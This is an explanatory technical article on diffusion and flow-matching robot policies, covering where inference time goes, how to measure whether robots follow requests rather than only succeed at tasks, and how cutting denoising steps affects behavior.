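# Inference speed and faithfulness to requests in generative policies

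## How a generative policy turns a request into behavior, and where the time goes

A generative policy is a controller that samples actions or plans from a learned distribution, given its observations and a request. Most use methods from image generators. The sampler starts from random numbers, and a neural network refines them over several passes into a short stretch of movement. The main alternative is a regression policy, which maps each observation to one action in a single pass. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two at length. Generative policies are slow because they run the network several times per decision. Engineers speed them up by cutting the number of passes, training a student network that needs fewer, or planning less far ahead, and any of these can change what the robot does. Deployers want to know how much a given speedup reduces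 fidelity, which is how closely the behavior matches the request, whether or not it scores well otherwise.

The running example here is the Walker, a two-legged robot in a physics simulator. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy to control it using target values between 0 and 1 for five attributes: speed, torso height, stride length, preference for one leg, and "humanness" (how much the gait resembles a person's). The scale is relative to the training data, so a speed of 0.5 does not mean 0.5 metres per second. At a torso height of 0.9 the Walker barely bends its knees, and at 0.1 it moves along close to kneeling. To specify only speed and torso height, a user also supplies a mask, a row of ones and zeros that switches the other attributes off. In one test, the targets started at 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for torso height, then changed to 0.75 and 0.4 after 200 time steps.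 The targets and mask make up the request, while the robot's current physical state is the observation.

### From noise to a plan

The training data for the Walker is 3.2 million time steps of recorded movement at many speeds and heights. Dong and colleagues cut it into stretches of 32 time steps and labeled each stretch with its attribute strengths, using a separate scoring model that had learned from pairwise comparisons of clips. Then comes the noising. Take a recorded stretch $x_0$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them:

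$$x_t = \sqrt{\xi_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\xi_t$ falls from near 1 (almost all plan) to near 0 (almost all noise) as the noise level $t$ rises. The network is trained to predict $\epsilon$ from the mixture, the noise level and the stretch's attribute labels.

Sampling runs this backward. The controller draws pure noise, and the network predicts how much of it to remove. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the finished plan. The sampler then mixes some noise back in, at a slightly lower level than before, and repeats. Each such update is called a denoising step. Throughout, the controller keeps the first entry of the plan set to the robot's known state. The network trained on 200 noise levels, but the sampler uses only 10 of them for the Walker, a shortcut from a 2021 method called denoising diffusion implicit models (DDIM).

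Many current robot policies use a close relative of diffusion, flow matching, which is easier to write down. In the version that Pan and colleagues give, a straight line joins a noise draw $z$ to a recorded action $a$:

$$I_t = t\,a + (1-t)\,z$$

Time $t$ now runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (action). A point moving along the line from $z$ to $a$ has the constant velocity $a - z$, and the network learns to predict that velocity from the point, the time and the conditioning. Suppose one motor command should be 0.8 and the noise draw is −0.4, so the velocity is 1.2. A quarter of the way along, the point is at −0.1. Moving at the same velocity for the remaining three quarters of the time, it reaches 0.8.

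If the network always predicted the right line, a single jump would do. But many lines pass through the same noisy point, leading to different recorded actions, and squared-error training makes the network predict their average. The direction therefore shifts as the point moves. So the sampler integrates in small steps: evaluate the velocity, move a short way, evaluate again. This is Euler's method,

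$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, b_t(a_t \mid o, c)$$

with $b$ the learned velocity field, $o$ the observation and $c$ the request. A step size of $\delta = 0.1$ means ten steps. Each pass through the network is one function evaluation, and a denoising step may need more than one.

### From Diffuser to the controllers of 2026

*Diffusion Model for Planning*, a literature review by Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024), dates the first diffusion planner, Diffuser, to 2022. Decision Diffuser followed in 2023. Dong and colleagues count 20 sampling steps per plan for Diffuser and 100 for Decision Diffuser. *Diffusion Policy*, by Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), brought the approach to camera-driven robot arms. Its network generates only actions, not future states of the world, and encodes the camera images once, however many sampling steps follow. Using DDIM, Chi, Xu and colleagues trained the network on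 100 noise levels but sampled in 10 steps, which produced actions in 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

Two families of policies dominate the 2026 literature. Vision-language-action models are robot policies built on a pretrained model of images and text. According to *rMuscle* (2026), most recent ones add a diffusion "action expert", a smaller network that does the denoising. *MambaAct* (2026) calls ten denoising steps a common choice, while Nvidia's GR00T uses four. World action models generate future video and actions together. One example is Nvidia's DreamZero, which is built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters (Ye, Ge and colleagues, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). Another is the open-weight model in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), which has 7 billion parameters.

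### How the request gets in

For the Walker, an encoder turns each target strength into a token, multiplies it by the mask, and feeds the result to the denoising network at every step. This design distinguishes "as slow as possible" from "speed doesn't matter", since a zero alone could mean either. A user can also type a sentence, which a language model matches to the nearest entry in a stored list of instructions. For example, "please run faster" moves the speed target halfway from its current value to 1.

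Vision-language-action models take the sentence directly. In the robot policy *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), a 3-billion-parameter backbone processes the language command as tokens, alongside two or three camera images. A 300-million-parameter action expert then runs the ten Euler steps. The backbone's work on the images and command doesn't depend on the noisy actions, so the software does it once and reuses the stored result at every step.

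In both designs the request is one more input to a network. Nothing in the basic sampler checks the finished plan against it, and the network may lean on the request heavily or hardly at all. Guidance is the usual way to make it lean harder. The technique comes from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, and was meant for images. One network learns to make predictions both with the condition and without it, with a null token standing in for the missing condition. (For the Walker, a mask of all zeros does the job.) At sampling time the two predictions combine as

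$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_{\text{conditioned}} - w\,\epsilon_{\text{unconditioned}}$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ this is just the conditioned prediction. Above zero, the sampler starts from the unconditioned prediction, goes through the conditioned one, and carries on past it. If the two predictions for some entry of the plan are 0.4 and 0.6, then $w = 1.5$, the setting that Dong and colleagues use, gives 0.9. They observed that larger scales made the robot switch attributes faster but could produce plans it can't physically carry out. (Scales from different papers don't compare directly, because some conventions put "no guidance" at 1.)

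Guidance needs two predictions per step, so it doubles the number of function evaluations. Not every robot policy applies it to actions. The sampling rule that Black and colleagues give for π0 has no unconditioned term, and *MAWAM* (2026), a world action model for several cooperating robots, applies guidance only to the video it generates.

### Planning far, acting briefly

One call to the policy usually produces a sequence of actions, called an action chunk. The chunk's length in time steps is the planning horizon, and the number of actions the robot carries out before the next call is the execution horizon. Chi and colleagues separated the two so that the robot would commit to a movement long enough to be smooth but still replan often enough to react.

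The Walker plans 32 time steps, executes the first action and discards the rest. It still needs the long plan because a single time step doesn't show stride length. *Any2Act* (2026) generates two seconds of movement and executes the first second, which is 30 actions. π0 generates 50 actions per chunk. The humanoid controller *Being-M0.7* (2026) generates 30 commands per query and executes them at 50 per second, so each chunk covers 0.6 seconds.

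The sampling time per action depends on the execution horizon. The Walker's policy uses its whole sampling time to produce one action. *Any2Act* takes 180 milliseconds to sample a chunk on an H200, a data-center processor, but the robot executes 30 actions from each chunk, so the time per action is 6 milliseconds. The drawback is that a new request given mid-chunk has no effect until the controller next calls the policy.

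### Why a robot cannot wait

A simulator can pause while the network computes, but a real robot's surroundings keep changing. Ye and colleagues say a robot needs to react within tens of milliseconds, and their first, unoptimized version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to compute each chunk of actions. With synchronous inference, which *OpenWAM* (2026) uses for its evaluations, the robot pauses whenever it runs out of actions. DreamZero instead computes the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. Each chunk lasts 1.6 seconds, so the robot can keep moving as long as the next one is ready within that time. The new chunk is still based on an observation from before the computation began, so the team aimed to keep the computation under about 200 milliseconds.

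*RealtimeWAM* (2026) sped up two existing world action models by factors of about 9 and 11 without retraining them. Average success across five real-world tasks rose by 17.2 and 37.2 percentage points over the slow versions. In one task, stacking shuttlecocks on a moving conveyor belt, the slow version reaches for a position the shuttlecock has already left. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) also measured delays other than the model's computation time. These came from cameras, communication and the robot's physical response, and a faster sampler does not reduce them.

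### A cost model

To a good approximation, the time for one call is

$$\text{latency} = \text{fixed encoding time} + \text{steps} \times \text{cost per step}$$

The fixed part is the time for work done once per call, mostly processing the images and the instruction. The time per step grows with guidance, the planning horizon and the number of candidate plans. Dong and colleagues generate candidates for each action of the Walker by drawing several noise samples and denoising all of them, then keep the plan that their scoring model rates closest to the request. All the candidates can share one encoding pass, as *VLA-ATTC* (2026) points out for vision-language-action models, so extra candidates increase only the time per step.

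How much each factor slows inference depends on the hardware. Ye and colleagues run the two guidance predictions in parallel on two processors, which cuts the time per step by 47 percent and removes nearly all of the delay added by the second prediction. They also found that generating only actions, without video, would save very little time in a model of DreamZero's size, because inference time depends mostly on the number of steps and the depth of the network. A shorter planning horizon may save less time than expected for the same reason.

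The Walker's timings fit the formula very closely. An action takes 0.286 seconds at 10 steps, 0.145 at 5 and 0.089 at 3. Each step takes about 28 milliseconds, and the fixed overhead is only about 4 milliseconds, which is close to the measurement error. With no camera images to encode, time is nearly proportional to the number of steps.

DreamZero, by contrast, takes 350 milliseconds at 4 steps and 150 at 1, so cutting the steps fourfold makes it only 2.33 times as fast. The three extra steps add 200 milliseconds, so if the formula holds, each step takes about 67 and the fixed part about 83. Even with instantaneous sampling, DreamZero would still take those 83 milliseconds. Unlike the Walker's three timings, these two can't test the formula, because a straight line fits any two points.

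Other published timings fall in between or lower. *EWAM* (2026) is another world action model. *SnapFlow* (2026) timed π0.5, the successor to π0, on a data-center card, and *AdaVLA* (2026) timed it on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to fit on the robot. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) timed its own vision-language-action model on an older desktop card. The last column of the table gives measured values for the Walker and *EWAM* and values computed from the formula for the rest.

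| Controller | Steps | Latency (ms) | Fixed part (ms) | Per step (ms) | Speedup from halving the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (Dong and colleagues) | 10 | 286 | 4 | 28 | 1.97× |
| *EWAM*, RTX 5090 | 10 | 464 | 52 | 41 | 1.80× |
| π0.5 on an A800 (*SnapFlow*) | 10 | 274 | 60 | 21 | 1.64× |
| DreamZero on two GB200s (Ye and colleagues) | 4 | 350 | 83 | 67 | 1.62× |
| *From Pixels to Actions*, RTX 3090 | 10 | 283 | 114 | 17 | 1.42× |
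| π0.5 on a Jetson AGX Orin (*AdaVLA*) | 10 | 954 | 396 | 56 | 1.41× |

The fixed part takes 22 percent of the total time in one π0.5 row and 42 percent in the other, although both rows describe the same model. This variation probably explains why papers disagree about where the time goes. *MambaAct* treats repeated denoising as the largest use of time, while *VLA-ATTC* attributes the vast majority of the time to encoding and reports that only 27 of π0's 86 milliseconds go to actions. Both can be right, on different chips and with different code. In *From Pixels to Actions*, compiling the software cut the time per step from about 38 milliseconds to 17, but the fixed part only from about 134 to 114, so dropping steps saves less time in the compiled version.

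Even cutting a policy to a single step gives a limited speedup. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) timed five architectures, four with a ten-step baseline and one with a four-step baseline, and found that using one step made the whole call 1.5 to 3.4 times faster. In the official π0, encoding took 83 percent of the one-step call.

A paper may also measure latency with one sampler setting and success rate with another. *MAWAM* uses 25 video steps and 50 action steps on its benchmarks, but 4 video steps and 8 action steps to drive its robots in real time. *From Pixels to Actions* reports latency for 2 steps alongside success rates for 10, and notes that using fewer steps also changes the sampled actions.

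## What it means to follow a request, and why task success does not show it

Using fewer sampling steps changes a policy's actions, but the new actions can still be exactly what the user asked for. A deployer judging a speedup therefore needs a definition of fidelity that compares behavior with the request rather than with the slower policy's behavior. The Walker is the easiest case to start with because its requests are already numbers.

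### When the request is a set of numbers

Let $v$ be the target strengths, $m$ the mask, and $\zeta(\tau)$ the strengths that a scoring model measures in the movement $\tau$ the robot actually made. Dong and colleagues define the mismatch as

$$d = \sum_i m_i\,|v_i - \zeta_i(\tau)|$$

so attributes that the user switched off add nothing. Suppose the request is a speed of 0.5 and a torso height of 0.8, and the robot shows 0.6 and 0.75. The two errors are 0.1 and 0.05, for a mean absolute error of 0.075. The robot's stride length doesn't enter into it.

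The team ran many trials, each with its own starting state, targets and mask, and plotted the share of trials whose error fell below each threshold. The area under that curve is the policy's score, and higher is better. With attribute labels computed by a script, the Walker's diffusion planner scored 0.621, and the best of three alternatives scored 0.445.

The error thresholds for these areas run on a logarithmic scale, so halving every error adds the same amount to the area whether the errors were large or small. On a linear scale, the area would equal one minus the average error. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, that would be above 0.8, because about 90 percent of trials had an error below 0.1, but the reported area is 0.628. An area of 0.62 does not mean that the robot followed 62 percent of requests.

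There is also a circularity. The scoring model that labels the training data and picks the plans also grades the result, so a quirk in the model could raise the grade without bringing the robot any closer to the request. Dong and colleagues therefore asked people as well. They set one attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 in turn, shuffled the three videos, and had evaluators sort them. In total, 424 evaluators completed 2,160 questionnaires. For the Walker, sorting accuracy was 93.75 percent when the policy had learned from human labels and 70.23 percent when it had learned from the script's labels. The area metric ranks the two versions the other way round, at 0.597 and 0.621. (Each area probably comes from a scoring model trained on that version's own labels, so the two may not be comparable.)

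Sorting checks only order. A robot that moved at speeds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for those three requests could get a perfect sorting score and still have a mean error of 0.2.

### Fidelity, quality, diversity and success

Sample quality measures whether the movement is realistic and physically possible. A Walker that runs realistically at 0.9 when the user asked for 0.1 has high sample quality but low fidelity. Improving one can worsen the other, as happened with the Walker at large guidance scales.

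Diversity is how much the behavior varies from one sample to the next. It counts against fidelity only in the aspects of behavior that the request specifies. If the user specifies only speed, ten samples can have ten different stride lengths, but they should all move at the requested speed.

Task success means that the outcome passes the benchmark's check, such as the can being in the drawer. It usually doesn't measure how the robot got there. To test this in vision-language-action models, *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reran failed episodes with a new random seed, with a verbal correction, and with the opposite correction. The models gave the corrections varying amounts of attention, but their actions didn't reflect them.

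### When the request is a sentence

There is no scale from 0 to 1 for "turn left". The usual substitute is a counterfactual instruction pair, which means giving two different instructions in the same scene and checking both runs. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, have the most exact version, for models that drive cars. Each of their pairs fixes the map, the traffic and the simulator's random seed. The two instructions are both feasible but exclude each other, such as turning left and going straight. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the two results (1 for success, 0 for failure), then

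$$\text{individual success} = 100\left\langle \frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\right\rangle \qquad \text{paired success} = 100\,\langle s_0 s_1\rangle$$

where the angle brackets average over all pairs. A car that always turns left scores 50 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Across six models in the CARLA driving simulator, 93.2 percent of successful runs had no successful counterpart. Low skill explains part of this. The best model, LMDrive, completed only 12.24 percent of individual requests, so if its successes had fallen at random, about 88 percent of them would have lacked a successful counterpart. But they don't look random, because LMDrive completed 14 instructions under all three wordings tested and never completed the opposite instruction.

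Comparing planned paths depends less on skill. On recorded road scenes, the correct paths for a pair of instructions differed by almost 4 metres on average, but the paths that four models predicted differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres. So the instruction had very little effect on where these models planned to go. Ordinary driving scores can fail to show this at all. In reconstructed real-world scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 100 for safety, 97.17 for driving, and zero for paired success.

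Even a policy whose behavior changes with the request may not be following it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed for six vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. When they swapped the requested object with another one, five models went almost exclusively to the spot where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 also usually went there, but reached the object itself in 42 of 200 trials. When they instead left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, three models went to the same place as before. The other three, all from the π family, changed course, but mostly toward where the newly requested object had stood in its own training scene. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which altered instructions trigger other demonstrated behaviors even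 when these don't satisfy the request.

For language, fidelity is the degree to which each instruction in a pair produces behavior that satisfies that instruction. A policy can respond to every change of wording and still have no fidelity if its behavior satisfies neither instruction.

### Some hard cases

When a can is the only object on a table, "pick up the can" has no feasible alternative, so there is no pair of requests to test, and any competent policy appears to follow the request. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in robot experiments with only one plausible target in the scene, most policies can succeed on manipulation skill alone.

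Vague requests are harder to follow. "Run faster" doesn't specify torso height, and the Walker's mask can express that omission. When Dong and colleagues replaced their encoder with a simpler one that used zero to mean both "leave it open" and "as low as possible", the area under the error curve fell from 0.621 to 0.544.

A sentence has no mask to mark what it constrains, and it can rule something out without mentioning it. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, trained a robot to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they later asked only for the apple, the robot often added the banana too. The instruction never mentions the banana, but most people would take it to exclude the banana, and Fang and colleagues treat adding it as a failure. In a reasonable test, the testers have to decide how to interpret such instructions before the robot moves.

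### Requests that conflict with habit

The banana is an example of habit overriding a request, and Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, to measure how often this happens. It takes familiar scenes from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and pairs each one with a request for a feasible task that the policy saw rarely or never in that scene. Of the 50 tasks, 15 have a target that used to be a background object, 10 name a different object, 10 are long tasks with new targets, and 15 involve objects absent from the fine-tuning data. Each policy gets 50 trials per task.

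A trial counts as a faithful success if the robot completed the instructed task, and as a biased success if it completed the scene's original task instead. The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touched the instructed object, whether or not the robot finished the task. All figures in the table are percentages averaged over the suites.

| Policy | Success on ordinary LIBERO | Grounding on LIBERO-CF | Faithful success | Biased success |
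|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

On ordinary LIBERO, the three policies look almost equally good. But on LIBERO-CF, π0.5 completes the wrong task more than four times as often as the right one, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly ever follows the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT is a regression policy, so sampling can't cause the problem. World action models also have this problem. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.1 percent success and 14.4 percent grounding for OpenWAM, before a change in training that raised both steeply.

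Fang and colleagues also ran the 15 background-object tasks with the habitual object removed from the scene. The instructions and the networks stayed the same, but average grounding rose from 39.0 to 64.4 percent and success from 20 to 40 percent. Removing the object raised the scores by taking away a distraction, without making the policies any better at following instructions. The one-object table is a more extreme case of the same effect.

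Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same behavior in two vision-language-action models and two world action models. When the instruction named another visible, reachable object, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 percent of simulated trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13.0 percent. On a real robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8 percent of trials and for the requested one in 10.8 percent.

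Language does affect these policies' behavior. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success at the original tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 percent. But scrambling the instruction is a weak test of fidelity, because a drop in success shows only that the words affect the behavior somehow. π0.5 passes that test even though it mostly picks up the wrong object.

### The right object, and then a failure

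A robot that reaches for the requested object and drops it has followed the request as far as its skill allowed. A success rate counts this the same as ignoring the request, so the grounding rate is used to tell the two apart.

Fang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot, with ten trials per instruction. Asked for a can of Pringles, the robot went for the Pringles eight times and picked them up twice. Asked for the left of three identical cups, it went for the left cup twice and succeeded once. The other eight times it picked up the middle cup, which was the one used in training. The success rates are 20 and 10 percent, too close to distinguish with ten trials each, but the grounding rates are 80 and 20 percent. A better grip would address most of the Pringles failures, but most of the cup failures call for a policy that uses the word "left".

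In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the researchers replaced a scene's usual instruction with one for another task in the same scene. π0.5 completed the instructed task in 28 percent of episodes, the scene's usual task in 30 percent, and neither in 42 percent. Without a count of which task the policy attempted, those 42 percent could be failed attempts at either one.

Contact is a crude measure. On the background-object tasks, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 percent of trials and the habitual one in 37.1 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent, so in some trials it touched both. Contact with the right object also does not show whether the robot would have put it in the right place.

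### Keeping the instruction and changing the image

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, held the instruction and the robot's state fixed and varied the image. Their flow-matching policy had learned short movements in a named direction, such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. The main measure is the share of 100 trials in which the arm ended up on the side named in the instruction, so guessing would score 0.5.

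The policy scored 0.98 with the matching image, which looks like nearly perfect instruction following, but only 0.63 with no image and 0.66 with a mismatched image from the same scene. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it scored 0.35, and the arm went against the instruction more often than it followed it.

The no-image result is the weakest evidence, because the policy had never had to act without an image, and unfamiliar input can degrade any behavior. The opposite-movement result is stronger, because those images were ordinary and the score fell below chance. Some of these cases may still be unfair, such as when the instruction is to move upward to approach the target but the image shows the target below, so no movement can do both. The experiment also tested only one policy, trained on brief movements, so it can't establish how common the problem is in policies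 that perform whole tasks.

### How a policy can succeed without the instruction

Lian and colleagues directly tested whether a model needs language to succeed on a benchmark. They trained a vision-language-action model with images but no instructions, then evaluated it on 24 simulated household tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials, compared with 47.8 percent for the same model trained with instructions.

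Their explanation starts from how people collect robot data. An operator typically sets up a scene and performs one task in it over and over, so the scene gives the task away. The paper expresses this as an inequality:

$$I(\ell;\,a \mid v) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the action $a$ reveals about the instruction $\ell$ beyond what the image $v$ reveals. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the image. If every scene has exactly one task, the right side is zero, so the left side is too. Training on such data does not reward the network for using the instruction, and for the same reason, testing on such scenes can't show whether it does.

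LIBERO is a good check of whether a policy follows the request, because three of its four suites pair each scene with one task, while the Goal suite uses one scene for ten tasks. The image-only model did about as well as the full model on the first three suites but succeeded only 9.8 percent of the time on Goal, almost exactly the 10 percent expected from a robot that can do all ten tasks but picks one at random.

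### What an unchanged success rate can hide

The gap between the two models also shows roughly how well each benchmark could detect a loss of fidelity. Suppose an engineer cuts a policy from ten denoising steps to one, and the faster policy keeps all its manipulation skill but stops using the instruction. It would then behave much like Lian and colleagues' image-only model, so its success rate would fall by about the amount in the last column.

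| Benchmark | Success with instructions (%) | Success without (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 47.8 | 44.6 | 3.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 | 7.6 |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8 | 99.6 | −0.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0 | 86.0 | 6.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 | 87.6 |

If a policy ignored its instructions entirely, its success rate would rise slightly on LIBERO-Object and fall by about 3 points on RoboCasa. The RoboCasa drop is within the margin of error, which is about 4 points for a difference between two models with 50 trials on each of 24 tasks. A paper could therefore truthfully report that its one-step policy matches the ten-step original on these benchmarks even if the one-step policy ignores the instructions.

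LIBERO-Goal would reveal that loss immediately, but a policy that replays a memorized movement for each instruction would also do well on it as long as the objects stay where they were in training.

Zhang and colleagues blocked one of the routes by which the instruction reaches the actions in π0.5, leaving the route through the image intact. In the original scenes, the robot still reached the requested object in 199 of 200 trials, so testing there would not have revealed the change. In scenes where the object had moved, the block raised the number of correct reaches from 29 to 64 out of 200. (The 29 comes from a stricter count than the earlier 42.) This change improved fidelity, but a harmful one could also go unnoticed in the original scenes.

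A faster sampler can also lower the success rate by making the grip a little less precise, even if the robot still reaches for the right object every time. An engineer who looked only at the success rate might then go back to ten steps to fix an instruction-following problem that the policy doesn't have.

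## Taking fewer denoising steps with the same model

The number of denoising steps is a setting in the sampler, so an engineer can cut it from ten to two without retraining the policy. With fewer steps, the sampler moves further on each of the network's predictions and can produce a different action.

### A worked example with two actions

Suppose a robot can pass a post on the right (+1) or on the left (−1), and the user has asked for the right. The policy has learned to follow the request imperfectly, so given the request and the observation, it assigns probability 0.9 to +1 and 0.1 to −1. It uses flow matching's straight path from noise to action, and its network predicts the average velocity without error.

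At the start, the sampler has only a noise draw $z$, which contains no information about the action at the other end of the line. The average action is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average velocity is $0.8 - z$. One step of length 1 therefore ends at $z + (0.8 - z) = 0.8$ for any noise draw, and no recorded action had that value.

With two equal steps from a noise draw of zero, the first covers half the time at a velocity of 0.8 and reaches 0.4. This point contains information about the action. A line that passes through 0.4 at the halfway mark started at −0.2 if it leads to +1, and at 1.8 if it leads to −1. Gaussian noise is about five times as likely to be near −0.2 as near 1.8, so the odds of +1 rise from 9:1 to about 45:1. The average action is now 0.956, and the second step ends there.

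The same thing happens with any number of steps. The velocity at a point $x$ and time $t$ is

$$b_t(x \mid o, c) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a \mid x, o, c] - x}{1 - t}$$

and the last step covers all of the remaining time, $1-t$, so it always ends at the average of the actions that are still possible. Extra steps help because the point has usually moved close to one action by then, which makes the others very unlikely. The table gives the final action for three noise draws.

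| Noise draw | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −1.00 |

With a noise draw of −2, the robot heads almost straight for the post when the policy uses two denoising steps. With four steps, it passes the post on the left, against the request. The policy gives −1, a pass on the left, a probability of 0.1, and with enough steps the lowest tenth of noise draws end there, so the four-step result isn't a sampling error.

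So extra steps reproduce what the policy learned more exactly, including its mistakes. The average distance from the requested +1 is 0.2 either way, because one step is always off by 0.2, while many steps are exactly right nine times out of ten and off by 2 the tenth time. If +1 means "fast" and −1 means "slow", a robot that always moves at 0.8 may well be better, but if +1 and −1 are the positions of two holes for a peg, many steps are better because 0.8 misses both holes.

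### How much the request leaves open

If the request and the observation allow only one action, the average is that action, and a single step reaches it exactly. If +1 has probability 0.99 and −1 has the rest, one step ends at 0.98. If each has probability 0.5, it ends at 0, where the post is. The error from cutting steps therefore depends on how uncertain the action remains given the request and the observation. "Go around the post" leaves more uncertainty than "pass the post on the right", so one-step sampling should do more harm when the request is vague than when it is precise.

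A policy can have little uncertainty about its action and still not follow the instruction. If it always carries out a scene's usual task, whatever the instruction, it has only one action to choose from, and a single denoising step reproduces that action perfectly.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper-DP3*, argue that robot actions are generally close to the easy case. They cut 2,500 simulated episodes into about 20,000 stretches of 32 time steps and split each stretch into frequency components, from slow to fast. The slowest component held 93.2 percent of the energy, and the slowest two held 98.5 percent. From this they derive an upper bound on the error of the best possible denoiser, which for two steps is about 0.25 percent of the variation in the data. Their small policy uses two DDIM steps and averages 63.2 percent success on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated manipulation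 benchmark, against 55.2 percent for the best alternatives they tested.

The derivation assumes that the actions follow a single Gaussian distribution, which has one peak, so it doesn't cover a choice between left and right, where the distribution has two. Smoothness doesn't solve this, because the paths on both sides of the post are smooth. The policy also receives only a 3D scan of the scene and the robot's state, with no instruction, so its success rate doesn't measure how taking two steps affects faithfulness to requests. The result still matters for policies whose request and observation together determine the choice. Their actions then vary only slightly around one smooth path, and averaging them does little harm.

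### The Walker at ten, five and three steps

Dong and colleagues measured how closely the Walker matched its requests at three step counts. The score is again the area under the error curve. Most step-count experiments on robots report only task success.

| Steps | Seconds per action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.286 | 0.628 ± 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.145 | 0.621 ± 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.587 ± 0.019 |

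They conclude that using five steps instead of ten halves the time without a significant loss, and that the decline becomes noticeable only at three. Taken at face value, the numbers support the first claim better than the second. The score drops by 0.007 from ten steps to five, which is far less than the spread, and by 0.034 from five steps to three, which is only slightly more than the combined spread of the two scores (about 0.030).

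The scores on the flat part of the curve also have a problem. According to the text, all three scores are for the Walker with script-made labels. The paper's main results, which use the default of ten steps, are 0.621 ± 0.023 for the Walker and 0.628 ± 0.026 for the one-legged Hopper. The table's ten-step score is identical to the Hopper's main result, including the spread, and its five-step score is identical to the Walker's. Two such coincidences are hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that someone copied at least one number from the wrong place. If the Walker's real ten-step score is 0.621, the five-step row may just repeat that measurement, in which case the table has no five-step result.

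In an experiment on noisy training data, Dong and colleagues report a second Walker score for the original, clean data. It is 0.634, which is 0.013 above the main result for what appears to be the same setup. This gap gives an idea of how much scores vary between runs, and it is nearly twice the reported difference between ten and five steps.

The three-step score matches no other number in the paper, so it's probably a real measurement. It is 0.03 to 0.05 lower than the ten-step score, whichever of the three candidates (0.621, 0.628 or 0.634) is correct. By comparison, replacing the encoder that separates "as low as possible" from "leave it open" lowered the Walker's score by 0.077. Taking three steps therefore seems to reduce the Walker's fidelity modestly, and the effect of taking five is unknown.

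This controller may tolerate fewer denoising steps better than most because it keeps only the best of several candidate plans, which often discards bad samples, and because it replans after every action. A policy that executes 30 actions from a single sample lacks both protections.

### What happens at one step

For robots that follow instructions, published tests mostly show that success rates stay nearly flat as denoising steps are removed, then fall at the lowest step counts. *Flex-π* (2026) and *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance* (2026) each present a world action model and vary the number of steps on RoboTwin 2.0. The success rates below are averages over the benchmark's clean and randomized scenes.

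| Steps | *Flex-π*, success (%) | *Flex-π*, latency (ms) | *World Action Learning via Interaction-Centric Spectral Latent Guidance*, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.6 | 85 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 94.6 | 60 | 93.0 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 53 | 93.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 49 | 80.5 |

*Flex-π* ran in a mode that denoises only the actions, so each step adds only about 4 milliseconds to a fixed 45. Going from two steps to one saves 4 milliseconds but loses 42 percentage points, which seems unlikely to be worthwhile in any deployment.

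Averaging helps explain why the cut from two steps to one is the harmful one. With one step, the sampler outputs an average over all the actions possible under the policy. With two, the second prediction can depend on where the first one led. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two models lose very different amounts on the same benchmark. The worked example assumed a perfect network, and a real one may also make larger errors when its input is pure noise. With one step, there is no later step to correct those errors.

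Some policies succeed as often with fewer steps. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) reports that a standard flow-matching policy and a modified version each had equivalent success with one step and with ten on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tabletop tasks. The two-action example would explain this if the instruction and image leave little uncertainty about which action to take, but nobody measured that uncertainty, so this explanation is a guess.

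DreamZero has much more to gain from a single step, which more than halves its latency. Ye and colleagues tested it on clearing a table, where the robot has to put five pieces of trash in one bin and five pieces of dishware in another. Task progress, the share of items cleared, averaged 83 percent over ten trials at four steps and 52 percent at one. (The four-step version is already a shortcut. The original sampler took 16 steps, and the team got down to an effective four by reusing the last velocity whenever its direction had barely changed.)

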